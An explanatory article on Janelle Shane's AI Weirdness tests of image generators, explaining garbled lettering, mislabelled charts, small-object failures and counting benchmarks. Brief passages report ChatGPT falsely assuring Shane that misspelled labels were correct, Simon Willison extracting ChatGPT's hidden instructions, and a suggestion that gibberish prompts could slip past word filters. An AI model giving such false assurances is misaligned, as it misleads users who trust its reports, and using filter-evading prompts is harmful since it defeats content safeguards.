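# Janelle Shane's AI Weirdness posts on image generators

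## Who is Janelle Shane, and how did the image generators she tested work?

Janelle Shane is an optics researcher who has written AI Weirdness, a blog about the odd things that artificial intelligence programs produce, since 2016. A list of computer-written recipes that called for shredded bourbon and chopped water drew her in, according to her Scientific American interview, *Please Don't Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*. New Atlas' *The wonderful weirdness of neural nets* describes her day job, developing computer-controlled holograms for studying the brain. Her 2019 book on how AI works, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, takes its title from a pickup line that an AI wrote. The blog was still running in late 2026. For that year's list of October drawing prompts, Shane (2026) trained char-rnn, a tiny text network from 2015, on 42,000 racehorse names. She had first tried the much newer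 Gemma 3, but gave up when it suggested "The Autumnal Autumning" twice in one list.

From January 2021, many of Shane's posts were about text-to-image generators, which make a picture from a written description called a prompt. She had tried an earlier one, AttnGAN, which tended to produce grey geometric blobs when given a prompt it couldn't handle. The newer generators could handle almost any prompt to some degree, and their best pictures were good enough to suggest that they could draw whatever a person asked for. Most of her posts about them concern how far a good picture supports that belief. The answer depends partly on how the programs turn words into pictures, which their makers changed several times between 2021 and 2025.

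### CLIP

OpenAI presented two models, DALL-E and CLIP, in January 2021. DALL-E drew pictures from prompts, and CLIP scored how well a picture matched a piece of text. In *Searching for Bernie*, Shane called CLIP "essentially an art critic". She explained that to tell whether a photograph shows a pizza or a calzone, you compare CLIP's scores for the photograph with "this is a pizza" and with "this is a calzone".

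CLIP has two halves, one for text and one for pictures, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that went with them. *Tell Me a Picture* describes the training task as predicting which of nearly 33,000 snippets of text belonged to a given picture. Training moved the two lists closer together when picture and text matched and further apart when they did not. The score measures that closeness (the cosine of the angle between the two lists, if one treats them as arrows). Nobody had to draw up categories in advance, so CLIP could score a picture against nearly any phrase. It also learned the biases in how the internet pairs words with pictures. Shane noted that OpenAI itself had reported CLIP classifying people as criminals by their looks.

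OpenAI first used CLIP publicly to rank DALL-E's output. For each example prompt on its announcement page, OpenAI made 512 pictures and showed the 32 that CLIP scored highest. Shane had no access to DALL-E, and her first post about it, *What type of giraffe would you like today?*, used only those published examples.

### Big Sleep: steering a generator by its score

OpenAI kept DALL-E private but let anyone download CLIP, a model for scoring pictures. Within a day, according to *Alien Dreams*, ML Berkeley's 2021 history of the scene, programmers and artists had found that CLIP could also guide a program that makes pictures, a technique called CLIP-guided generation. A couple of weeks later, Ryan Murdock released Big Sleep, which joined CLIP to an existing generator, BigGAN.

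BigGAN takes a list of numbers and returns a picture, and small changes to the numbers make small changes to the picture. It has no input for a sentence. Its makers had trained it on about 1,000 categories of photographs that hired workers had labelled by hand. Big Sleep looks for numbers that happen to give a picture of what the prompt describes:

1. It picks numbers at random, and BigGAN turns them into a picture.
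2. CLIP scores the picture against the prompt.
3. The program calculates which way to nudge each number so that the score rises, and nudges them all a little. It can do this because both networks are, underneath, long formulas with slopes that a computer can work out.
4. BigGAN draws the picture again from the new numbers, and the program returns to step 2.

If G(z) is the picture that BigGAN makes from the numbers z, and s is CLIP's score, the program searches for the z that maximizes s(G(z), prompt). This score is the only criterion, so the program doesn't separately test whether the picture looks right to a person.

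Shane gave it the prompt "a cat singing a sea shanty". After about 20 minutes on a big processor, the random first guess had moved closer to the prompt, though the result was not nearly as good as the DALL-E pictures she had seen. She also made some progress with "a giraffe in the Great British Bakeoff", although BigGAN's categories included neither giraffes nor the baking show. CLIP's training data from the internet included both, so its scores could steer BigGAN towards pictures that BigGAN's own training had not included.

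The search very often went wrong. A run on "Spiderman delivering pizza" first refined what looked like a technicolor emu, then became chaotic, then recovered into something like Spiderman with a single slice, and finally turned plain white and stayed that way. Shane attributed such collapses to the search reaching extreme values, usually with strobing colours and large blank or striped areas. Other runs stalled. The image for "Tyrannosaurus Rex with lasers" gained finer and finer texture but kept looking like a dog. Three trials for the senator Bernie Sanders produced neon blobs from the start. The prompt "a photo of Bernie Sanders sitting on a chair and wearing mittens" eventually produced a very tiny Bernie, and Shane remarked that the combination had succeeded before by making its subject small.

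In the Spiderman run, the program produced a presentable picture, then kept working from the same prompt until the picture was blank. The picture a viewer saw depended on when someone stopped the program, which is worth remembering when looking at anyone's gallery from this period.

### A better generator in the same loop

Around April 2021, Murdock and Katherine Crowson replaced BigGAN with VQGAN, which researchers in Heidelberg had published in December 2020. The loop stayed almost the same. BigGAN had been built around a thousand kinds of object, but VQGAN stores a picture as a grid of small coded patches, so the search could change one area more or less separately from the rest. Max Woolf, who explained the method on his site minimaxir (2021), judged the results more coherent. People called the combination CLIP+VQGAN, and Shane used it for much of 2021.

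In *The art of asking nicely*, which the programmer Simon Willison (2021) linked to on 2 July, Shane first tested the prompt "a herd of sheep grazing on a lush green hillside", a scene that had given earlier networks trouble. After 450 rounds of the loop, she had a hillside with sheep "embedded like weird molars". This version could also start from a picture instead of random noise, so she removed the sheep from a picture of a real hillside and uploaded it to see whether the program would put them back. It destroyed the composition, added what may have been palm trees, and scattered the grass with objects that could have been sheep or cauliflower. The loop has no instruction to leave the rest of a picture alone, so it can make any change that raises the score. Adding praise and style words to the prompt gave her better-looking landscapes, but the sheep were still mostly unrecognisable.

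CLIP-guided generation was also slow. Each picture needed its own search, which Woolf likened to training a new model each time, and even small pictures took a couple of minutes on expensive hardware. The programmer defgsus, who had built a similar search loop at home, reported in *CLIPig animal transfer* (2021) that a picture took 137 seconds by one method and 194 by another. He showed his first try for each prompt because making 512 and choosing among them was impractical for him.

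### Diffusion models

DALL-E 2, which Shane began testing in 2022, belongs to a different family, called diffusion models. Engineers train a diffusion model by adding varying amounts of noise to real pictures and having the network estimate the noise they added. To make a new picture, the program starts with random noise, subtracts part of the network's estimate, and repeats until a picture remains.

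Diffusion and the CLIP loop both begin with randomness and proceed by small steps, but they use the prompt differently. Big Sleep's generator takes no text, and a separate model scores its attempts. In a text-to-image diffusion model, the network that draws the picture was itself trained on captioned pictures, and the prompt shapes its estimate at every step, so the system isn't pushed toward a neon blank by maximizing a score. Crowson had already combined the two methods in August 2021, using CLIP to steer a diffusion model, and Woolf found its pictures more realistic and less fantastical. DALL-E 2 still contains CLIP but uses it differently. One part of the system converts CLIP's numbers for the prompt into numbers for a matching picture, and a diffusion model draws from those.

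Shane noticed the improvement at once. In *AI versus corporate logos*, she called the pictures "particularly clear, coherent", though she spent the post on logos with hopelessly garbled lettering. DALL-E 2 could also make masked edits, in which the user erases part of a picture and the generator refills only that part. CLIP+VQGAN could not do this for the sheep. In *The emoji of the future*, Shane used masked editing to extend a grid of animal emoji. When she left a few real emoji in place, the new ones followed their style, while the same instruction without examples produced a quite different set. She still didn't think the results were "exactly stellar".

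Diffusion models kept improving for years. The One Useful Thing blog post *The recent history of AI in 32 otters* follows one prompt, "otter on a plane using wifi", through successive versions of Midjourney, another diffusion generator. In early 2022 the otter had melted fur. In 2023 it was photorealistic but had a strange keyboard, and in 2025 the photorealism was excellent. The post shows the best of the first four pictures each time.

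Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was a diffusion model that anyone could download and run. Its makers trained it on captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs scraped from the web. They used a subset chosen for its looks, which Willison estimated at about 600 million pairs. The model file was about 4.2 gigabytes, far too small to hold copies of the training pictures. Some of its creators later developed FLUX at their company, Black Forest Labs. Shane made her 2022 pictures with DALL-E 2, though they often look like what people were making with Stable Diffusion at the time.

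### ChatGPT as go-between, and then as illustrator

When DALL-E 3 came out in the autumn of 2023, ChatGPT users no longer wrote prompts for the image generator directly. They told ChatGPT what they wanted, and it wrote the prompt for DALL-E 3. In *Learn the mammals with DALL-E3*, Shane published both her request and ChatGPT's prompt. She had asked for a set of mammals on a plain white background, each clearly labelled. ChatGPT's prompt named a lion, an elephant, a kangaroo, a panda, a dolphin and a bat, and asked for a legible label beneath each. The picture included two giraffes, which neither she nor ChatGPT had mentioned, and most of the labels were wrong. Because she could read ChatGPT's prompt, she could tell that DALL-E 3 had made the mistakes.

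ChatGPT could rewrite a user's request heavily. In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) asked for a posh pelican with a monocle at the Monaco Grand Prix, and ChatGPT wrote four prompts, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image. He also recovered OpenAI's standing instructions to ChatGPT for the task, which were to write four varied prompts by default, replace the name of any recent artist with three adjectives, and swap the names of real people for generic descriptions without telling the user.

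ChatGPT handled requests for changes the same way. When Willison asked for bow ties on two characters, ChatGPT added a few words to the old prompt and sent it again with the same seed, the number that fixes the random starting noise. DALL-E 3 then drew a whole new picture. It had the bow ties and was remarkably close to the old one, but the boats had changed and a top hat had appeared. ChatGPT also did not see the finished pictures. In *Your guide to the Thanksgiving table*, Shane (2023) asked it whether the labels in one were spelled correctly. It first replied that it could read only the text of its own prompt, which she thought was probably correct. When she asked again, it assured her that the spelling was fine.

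With native image generation, the chat model makes the picture itself instead of passing the request to a separate image model. Willison recorded in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* that OpenAI announced this ability for GPT-4o in May 2024 and released it in March 2025, by which time Google's Gemini already offered it. GPT-4o builds a picture piece by piece, much as it writes a sentence, which is closer to the original DALL-E than to the diffusion models in between. It works from the user's own words and any pictures in the conversation. Willison uploaded a photo of himself and asked for a selfie with a bear. The result was clearly him, with a convincing grizzly, but it had a mangled slogan on his T-shirt and an extra earbud. For a while, ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3 for some users without telling them, so a picture credited to ChatGPT from that spring may be the work of either system.

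### How Shane tested them

Shane used much the same method with each generator. She wrote a short prompt, posted the pictures with the prompt, then changed a word or two and posted the new results. In *Generating images from an internet grab bag*, she changed "a toaster" to "a chrome toaster", and the logo of Google's Chrome browser appeared in the reflections. In *The Kitten Effect*, she went from one kitten in a basket to two, to ten and on to a vast herd, and the quality dropped as the number rose. In *AI imagines my cat in costumes* (2022), she kept the tortoiseshell cat and changed only the costume. Readers can try any of these prompts, and some did. In *AI is WEIRD* (2023), the education researcher Punya Mishra credited her experiments as the inspiration for his own series of prompts and results on educational illustrations.

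Shane's posts do not include statistics such as error rates, and she does not fix the number of tries beforehand. Her first DALL-E 2 post comes closest to a measurement when she remarks that a sign for the restaurant chain Arby's came out misspelled 10 times out of 10. She was also trying to provoke errors in that post, whose stated aim was to "mess up corporate logos".

This sequence of the main tests is based on the order of posts in AI Weirdness's subject lists and a few exact dates. The date for the logos is when Boing Boing reposted them in *AI tries to generate chain restaurant signs with hilarious results* (2022).

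| Date | Generator | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | DALL-E (OpenAI's examples only) | *What type of giraffe would you like today?* |
| Early 2021 | Big Sleep (CLIP and BigGAN) | *Searching for Bernie* |
| July 2021 | CLIP+VQGAN | *The art of asking nicely*, *Generating images from an internet grab bag* |
| By 3 June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | *AI versus corporate logos* |
| June to October 2022 | DALL-E 2 | *The Kitten Effect*, *How to disappear a platypus*, *AI recreates classic cereals* |
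| 28 October 2022 | DALL-E 2 | *AI imagines my cat in costumes* |
| Late 2022 | DALL-E and Midjourney | *AI Advent Calendar 2022* |
| After that calendar | DALL-E 2 | *The emoji of the future* |
| 20 November 2023 | DALL-E 3 | *Your guide to the Thanksgiving table* |
| From December 2023 | DALL-E 3 | *Learn the mammals with DALL-E3*, *An exercise in frustration* |

Stable Diffusion is missing because Shane seems never to have written a post with it, and the lists contain no test of native image generation either. The newest entry under generated images is about an AI imitation of Minecraft. In it, Shane explains that generative AI too close to the real thing generally does not interest her, but this one did because it was so broken.

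## Why did the generators misspell words and mislabel pictures?

Shane first tested DALL-E 2 on company logos, using only plain prompts such as "The local Waffle House" and "The Pizza Hut logo". The Waffle House signs were black and yellow with capital letters, but read "Wabflfe Fofle" and "Hafe Wouse". The pizza logos read "Pitza" and "pizza huza", and the Jeep logos "Jeeep" and "jepjerr". NASA, with only four letters, came out right about half the time. Arby's came out as "Abby's", "Abry's" or "Aibiy's", with the middle letters wrong in all 10 tries. Longer names were worse, with Tim Hortons becoming "Trinmm Thines" and "Thimma's HFFES". Vertical lettering on cans of Irn Bru, a Scottish soft drink, was mostly illegible.

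The rest of each picture was much better. The Irn Bru cans were orange with bright blue lettering. Signs for In-N-Out, a Californian chain, stood among palm trees under sunny skies, while many of the Tim Hortons signs had grey skies. DALL-E 2 also put bees in the Applebee's logo and small sneakers in the Snickers one. These additions suggest that DALL-E 2 had information about what a word means and roughly how it sounds, but little about which letters it contains.

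### Tokens and spelling

Most text models receive a prompt as numbers rather than letters. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, chunks that are often whole words, and replaces each with a number. The number for "stomach" doesn't encode its seven letters, so a model has to learn the spelling some other way.

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced DALL-E 2, lists poor lettering among the system's limitations and shows its attempts at a sign saying "deep learning". The researchers thought tokens were making the problem worse, because DALL-E 2 would have to see each token written out in its training pictures before it could learn to draw it. They also thought that CLIP's list of numbers for a picture, which DALL-E 2 draws from, may not record exactly how the words in the picture are spelled.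 They did not test either explanation.

Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) tested the token explanation in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*. They began with text encoders, the part of a generator that turns the prompt into numbers, and had them spell single words. The largest version of T5, a token-reading encoder that Google used in its Imagen generator, spelled 66% of the most common English words correctly. ByT5, which reads text byte by byte and so has access to the letters, spelled 98% correctly. When the team retrained all of T5 on spelling, it reached 90% on rare words but only 68% on the most common ones. Practice helped more with rare words because they break into pieces that recur in other words. T5 reads 87% of the most common words as single tokens, so practice on other words gives no clue to their spelling.

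The team then trained image generators on the same pictures for the same number of steps, changing only the encoder. Each generator drew four pictures of a sign for each of 500 words, and text-recognition software checked the results. Access to letters raised accuracy from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. The token-reading generators also got at least 10% of the most common words wrong in all four pictures, which never happened with the byte-reading ones. Shane's 10 failures out of 10 on Arby's look like the same problem, because a few of the signs should have come out right if DALL-E 2 had information about the spelling and only drew it badly.

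Low resolution is a weaker explanation. DALL-E 2 first generates a picture at 64 by 64 pixels and then enlarges it, but Liu's generators worked at that size too, and the best of them spelled most single words correctly.

Tokens do not explain every error. Even generators with access to letters sometimes dropped, repeated or merged them, and every model had difficulty with longer text. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the part of the generator that draws the image, which had trouble shaping and placing letters. Both problems probably affected Tim Hortons and the vertical Irn Bru lettering.

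### Words that nobody asked for

DALL-E 2 also added writing to pictures when no one had asked for it. In *Reading tea leaves*, Shane mentions that a picture of a pier in Halifax could be covered in scrawled versions of "Halifax". She connected this to a known weakness of CLIP, which may score a picture as a good match for a word because the word appears in it. The standard example is an apple with a paper sign reading "iPod". When Ramesh and colleagues tested CLIP on this picture, it gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%.

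In CLIP-guided generation, writing the prompt into the picture can therefore raise CLIP's score. DALL-E 2 relies on the score much less. It makes two candidate lists of numbers for the picture, keeps the one that better matches the prompt, and draws the picture from it. When Ramesh and colleagues gave its drawing stage CLIP's numbers for the apple with the sign, it drew apples and never an iPod. So the numbers held information about the apple even though CLIP's score had almost ruled it out.

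So Shane's explanation suits her 2021 generators better than DALL-E 2, whose stray writing more likely came from its training pictures. Liu and colleagues took a random sample of 100 pictures from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned pictures. They found text in about 71%, and in about 60% it corresponded to the caption. A generator trained on such pairs would learn to associate pictures of Halifax with the written word "Halifax". This is an inference, because OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on a different collection, but text that corresponds to the caption is probably common in most pictures scraped from the web.

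### Did the gibberish mean anything?

In June 2022, Daras and Dimakis, two computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that the nonsense words were a vocabulary. They asked DALL-E 2 for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then used the garbled subtitles as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced bugs about half the time. A prompt in which the bird phrase was "eating" the bug phrase sometimes produced birds eating bugs. Daras and Dimakis thought it plausible that the farmers were discussing birds that troubled their crops.

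Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that some strings led to random pictures and that finding reliable ones took a lot of trial and selection. They conjectured that CLIP's text half happens to give "Apoploe vesrreaitais" numbers close to those for "bird". They also saw a security problem, since a gibberish prompt might get past a filter that looks for forbidden words.

Shane tried the method herself, using garbled text from generated images as prompts. She asked for a message in tea leaves and got "Te at Ecnge", which produced cups of tea, tea growing on mountains and a stork. Text from another tea-leaf attempt produced energy drinks and plates of food. Three strings from a picture of Lucky Charms, a marshmallow cereal, produced mostly food, often in bowls. The label "cnlomeno", given to a snail in a list of common mammals, also produced food in bowls, along with some grand architecture. Words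 from a robot "saying something profound about language" produced invertebrates and more food.

Then she entered "wltlttf", a string from a very early neural network that invented paint colour names, not from DALL-E 2. This prompt also gave a crisp, identifiable set of pictures.

That control matters because the case for a vocabulary rests partly on gibberish giving clear pictures, and DALL-E 2 evidently gives clear pictures for almost any string. To support a vocabulary, the new pictures would have to match the original prompts more often than chance. Bowls of food are weak evidence for a cereal string if they also appear for a snail string. A better test would take many strings from pictures and many random ones, and have people who did not know the original prompts judge the matches. Neither the paper nor the post includes such a test.

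Shane called her experiments "anything but systematic", but guessed that the gibberish was not random. Some of it looked like a jumbled prompt, such as "Commmals" and "Almals" on the mammal chart, which are close to "common" and "mammals". She suggested that other strings suited the prompt only because they looked like writing, and that any relevant pictures they led to might be a coincidence. Her explanation claims less than the idea that the generator has a hidden vocabulary, and it fits the evidence on spelling better. A generator that has learned a word's spelling only roughly will draw something close to it, and CLIP may still recognise parts of the misspelled word when someone uses them as a prompt.

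### The right word on the wrong thing

Shane began asking DALL-E 3 for labelled charts, which revealed a different sort of mistake. Some labels were just misspelled. In *Chocolates, labeled*, she asked for a cross section of a chocolate, and ChatGPT's prompt to DALL-E 3 suggested ganache, caramel, nuts or fruit fillings. The picture had the labels "Ganachte", "Cnuts" and "Frufist", along with a correct "Caramel". ChatGPT had spelled the words correctly in its prompt, so the errors arose in DALL-E 3.

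Shane's guide to basic shapes, in *Shaped like information*, has both misspelled labels and labels on the wrong shapes. Of the ten labels she describes, only "circle" and "square" are spelled correctly, and both are on circles. A triangle is labeled "hectanbie", which would be wrong even if corrected to the nearest real word.

The posters in *Hey kids! What sound does a woolly horse-sheep make?* contain both faults. Shane had asked for common animals with their sounds in speech bubbles. An ordinary rooster says "qluck", a misspelling of roughly the right sound, while a chicken says "quack", which is spelled correctly but is the wrong bird's sound. Some bubbles contain an animal's name instead of a sound. Several animals are part sheep and part chicken, so no label could be right for them.

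A generator has to match each word to the right thing as well as spell it, so better spelling would not fix the chicken that says "quack". Ramesh and colleagues had earlier found that DALL-E 2 struggled with "a red cube on top of a blue cube". They suspected that CLIP's numbers record the colours and the cubes but not which cube has which colour. A labelled chart requires many more pairings at once. Their explanation may not apply to DALL-E 3, which is a later system, but the mistakes are similar.

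In a bonus post with more shapes, Shane remarked that the upper-left picture was usually a correctly labelled yellow circle and, in her mammal images, a correctly labelled lion. She wondered whether DALL-E 3 was biased toward that corner. The order of the prompt could also explain the pattern, since ChatGPT's published prompt for the mammals listed the lion first.

ChatGPT did not help catch the errors. When Shane asked it to describe the shapes, it wrote that they were "clearly labeled with their names". In *Flightless birds*, she asked about an unlabelled three-legged creature, and it identified the creature as a penguin. She thought ChatGPT had guessed from the prompt.

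### Lettering in 2025 and 2026

Spelling has improved a great deal since then. When OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025, it promised denser and smaller text but acknowledged that "results remain imperfect" (*The new ChatGPT Images is here*, 2025). *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey from April 2026, still called text the weakest area for nearly all models. It put GPT-4o's word accuracy at 61 to 83%, against less than 3% for the open-source models in the same comparison. That same month, OpenAI released Images 2.0, which developers know as GPT Image 2. The company said that earlier image models often got small text and dense compositions wrong, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026).

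*UltraText Bench* (2026), a test from October, supports OpenAI on this point. It has 432 prompts for things like menus, receipts and newspapers, half in English and half in Chinese, each with exact wording for between four and twelve areas of the picture. An AI judge compares the picture with the wording and rates it from 0 to 100. Correct and complete text counts for 60% of the rating, legibility for 30%, and placement and fit with the scene for 5% each. These are the English ratings, by the average number of characters in the prompt's required text:

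| Model | About 490 characters | About 1,020 characters | About 2,390 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 18.5 | 13.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI, 2025) | 75.8 | 61.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI, December 2025) | 97.3 | 92.3 | 77.2 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 98.8 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI, April 2026) | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 |

With Chinese included, the three OpenAI models scored 37.91, 57.96 and 99.35 overall. GPT Image 2 ran on its low quality setting, while the two older models ran on high. The ratings are not percentages of correct letters, and the judge makes mistakes. For example, it gave full marks to a picture of computer code with degraded small characters. But a few lenient ratings can't explain the gap between 38 and 99 on the longest English texts. All of these tasks are far harder than writing a five-letter restaurant sign.

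The language models now behind the pictures may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues had found one token-reading model that could spell, Google's PaLM. The version with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) spelled at least 99% of English words correctly, apparently because it had learned the spellings from its huge amount of training text. Native image generation gives the image generator access to a large language model of this general kind, which would help with spelling but not, by itself, with placing the letters.

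### Labels in 2025 and 2026

*UltraText Bench* provides much less evidence about the "square" label on the circle, because its prompts spell out every word and describe where it goes. Generators have a more mixed record at labeling diagrams, where they have to choose the words and attach each one to the right part.

Gary Smith, an emeritus economist at Pomona College, asked GPT-5 in August 2025 for a possum with five body parts labelled. He reported in Mind Matters' *What Kind of a “PhD-level Expert” Is ChatGPT 5.0?* (2025) that the possum was reasonable but four of the five labels were wrong. The nose label pointed to a leg and the tail label to a foot. Smith says he did not pick this example from dozens of attempts. When he then accidentally typed "posse", GPT-5 drew one with labelled body parts, including a "FAND" that pointed to a knee. According to his *GPT 5.0 Doesn’t Understand But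 Is Eager to Please* (2025), GPT-5 later corrected the spelling to "HAND" but not the placement, so the arrow still pointed to the knee.

The linguist Mark Liberman got similar results with a cat and a human hand, which he described in Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) as good pictures with absurd labels. When he uploaded an existing picture for GPT-5 to label, it did noticeably better, although a reader pointed out that one "hand" label was on an empty spot. One upload is weak evidence, but it suggests that GPT-5 was worse at drawing parts and labels together than at labelling parts already drawn.

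All of these predate GPT Image 1.5. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such systems, looked at a labeled picture of a bicycle from a newer version. He was probably writing in 2026, since a reader's comment mentions Claude Opus 4.6. Somebody had sent him the picture to show that his objections were out of date. He agreed that it looked impressive, but the label "seat stay", the name of a frame tube, pointed to a brake, "rear brake" pointed to the big gear at the back, and a label for a spoke pointed to blank space. These mistakes are smaller than a nose on a leg, but they are worse in a manual because a reader who is still learning the parts of a bicycle might miss them.

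Scientific diagrams have the same split. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) treats garbled labels and reversed relations, such as an arrow pointing the wrong way, as separate kinds of error. *SciFlow-Bench* (2026) reconstructs the network of boxes and arrows from a finished diagram and compares it with the original. It found that visual quality and correct structure often diverge, particularly in complicated diagrams.

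The most public case came in the summer of 2026, when the US State Department showed a map of Africa at an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro. Every country label was wrong, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1616*, and the file carried a signal that OpenAI's tools had produced it. The department blamed a team member's rushed revision. In Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026), Liberman wrote on 2 August that picture labelling "still goes badly wrong". One of his readers worked out that the coloured shapes roughly followed river basins instead of borders, which would mean that no country label could have been placed correctly. The signal doesn't show which OpenAI model made the map or what the prompt was, so the case is poor evidence about the newest model.

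A small test two weeks later gave better results. After a Kentucky school handed out a planner that called Illinois "Vitoiis", a Gizmodo reporter asked four chatbots for a labelled map of the United States (*Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use*, 2026). ChatGPT, Grok and Claude produced accurate ones. Google's Gemini, which makes pictures with Nano Banana, put Montana next to "Nontana". Nano Banana 2 scored 97 on *UltraText Bench*, but Gizmodo doesn't say which version Gemini used. The difference in tasks could also matter, because the generator is given every word in the benchmark, whereas for the map it has to supply 50 names and put each in the right place.

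*UltraText Bench* did not rate OpenAI's current model, which came out after Gizmodo's test. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (8 September 2026) says that pictures containing real-world information are now more accurate, but gives no error rate for labels.

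## Why did crowds, small objects and unusual animals go wrong?

Someone who asks for ten kittens in a basket may get eight kittens, ten kittens with misshapen faces, or ten good kittens and no basket. These faults need separate explanations, because a generator can make one less often and still make another. Shane's DALL-E 2 posts are mostly about bad drawing and missing animals. The best evidence on wrong numbers comes from researchers who later counted the objects in thousands of generated pictures.

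### The kitten effect

Shane first noticed the kitten effect in an older generator, a version of StyleGAN that made pictures of cats. It often did well enough with one cat but was terrible at a crowd of kittens. DALL-E 2's pictures were far more coherent, but they also got worse as she asked for more kittens. In a picture of ten kittens in a basket, one kitten had extra earholes in the middle of its face, and in a picture of a vast herd, one had extra eyes in its stomach. A herd of dogs came out much worse than a single dog, and a list of Lucky Charms marshmallows came out much worse than one marshmallow on a plate.

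Shane didn't find it obvious that DALL-E 2 would draw one kitten well but not ten. A prompt for ten kittens changes both the number of kittens and how much of the picture each one takes up. A prompt for a herd also makes the scene more unusual, because there can't be many photographs of kittens thundering across a plain.

Shane then asked for "A kitten sitting at the far end of a large room". The picture showed only one kitten, but it was small and looked far worse than the one in the basket. She guessed that the effect might depend on the size of the kittens rather than how many there were. The wood grain in the same picture was sharp, so DALL-E 2 had not simply run out of pixels, but she wrote that at this scale it had "run out of something nonetheless".

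### Six pixels for a kitten

The small size of the picture that DALL-E 2 draws first could be the cause. In the DALL-E 2 paper, Ramesh and colleagues reported that the system had trouble with detail in complex scenes, such as a dog in a green field and a view of Times Square. They suspected this was because the first picture is 64 by 64 pixels. Two more diffusion models then enlarge it, first to 256 by 256 pixels and then to 1,024 by 1,024.

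DALL-E 2's first version of a picture is 64 pixels wide, so a kitten that spans a tenth of the width is 6.4 pixels wide. If it is as tall as it is wide, it has about 41 pixels in total, including its ears, eyes and nose. A kitten that spans half the width has about 1,000. The small kitten covers more than 10,000 pixels in the finished picture, but the enlarging models have to add nearly all of that detail. They have only those few pixels to work from because they don't receive the prompt, which the researchers found gave no benefit.

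This would also explain the wood grain. Floorboards can have streaks almost anywhere and still look like wood, so an enlarging model can add sharp streaks with little information from the small picture. It needs more information to enlarge a kitten's face, which must have two eyes in the right places.

The link to Shane's kittens is an inference. Ramesh and colleagues expected a larger first picture to help but did not report training a version that used one. Another possible cause, also found in their paper, is that a single list of CLIP numbers has to represent the whole picture. When the researchers rebuilt pictures from only part of that list, the results kept the kinds of object but lost their exact shapes. The list may hold too little information about a small kitten, or about each kitten in a herd. Shane's kitten at the far end of the room fits both explanations.

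### Wrong numbers

A generator can draw every kitten well and still draw too many or too few. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* that none of the usual designs explicitly represents a requirement such as "exactly four objects". The number depends instead on what the model has learned about words and pictures in general.

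Image generators now draw very small numbers of objects well. GenEval, a standard test, asks for at most four objects. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists counting scores of 44% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 85% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and 89% for Qwen-Image, an open model.

The scores fall quickly after four. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, asked several generators for one to ten objects and had people check the results, because counting software makes mistakes on realistic pictures. There were 80 pictures for each number up to five and 40 for each larger number. This table gives the share with exactly the right number:

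| Objects requested | GPT-4o | FLUX.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 92.5% | 76.25% |
| 5 | 71.25% | 57.5% |
| 6 | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| 7 | 55% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 57.5% | 20% |
| 9 | 65% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 5% |

GPT-4o got the count right in only 5 of 40 pictures that were supposed to show ten objects. Both models did better with nine objects than with eight, possibly because nine fit a three-by-three grid.

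More training data and larger models did not solve the counting problem in Zhao's experiments. The team further trained three open models on up to 500,000 artificial pictures of 1 to 50 objects, but exact accuracy stayed below 23%. They blamed the random noise from which each image starts. In their retrained models, one sample of noise tended to give about 23 objects and another about 40, whatever number the prompt contained.

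In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked five open models, which they had not retrained, for between 2 and 30 everyday objects. People who did not see the requests counted the objects in 3,088 of the pictures. When asked for 12 to 30 objects, the models drew the exact number in 0 to 21% of pictures.

A model that always gets the count wrong could still draw more objects when the prompt asks for more, so Yue and Vance also compared pictures that started from the same noise. For requests between two and eight objects, the larger request produced more objects in 80 to 99% of the pairs whose counts differed. Between 12 and 25, the figure was 78% for Qwen-Image but 57% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, not much better than chance. Stable Diffusion's typical count stayed between about four and nine objects. Changing "twelve" to "twenty-five" in its prompt kept the picture's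 general composition and changed the count, but in no consistent direction.

Yue and Vance then started Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from a noisy picture of a grid that already held the requested number of objects. It drew the right number in 59% of these pictures, compared with 4% when it had only the words. So the model can draw a large crowd of the right size fairly often if the position of each object is already set.

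Without such a plan, objects may run into one another. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) calculated how many objects would remain if each landed at random in one of M places and objects in the same place merged. For n objects, the average is M[1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ]. With 100 places, a picture would lose about 0.4 objects out of 10, 1.8 out of 20 and 6.9 out of 40, so doubling the number requested roughly quadruples the loss. A merged pair could look a lot like Shane's kitten with the extra earholes, in which case the merger would make both the count and the drawing wrong.

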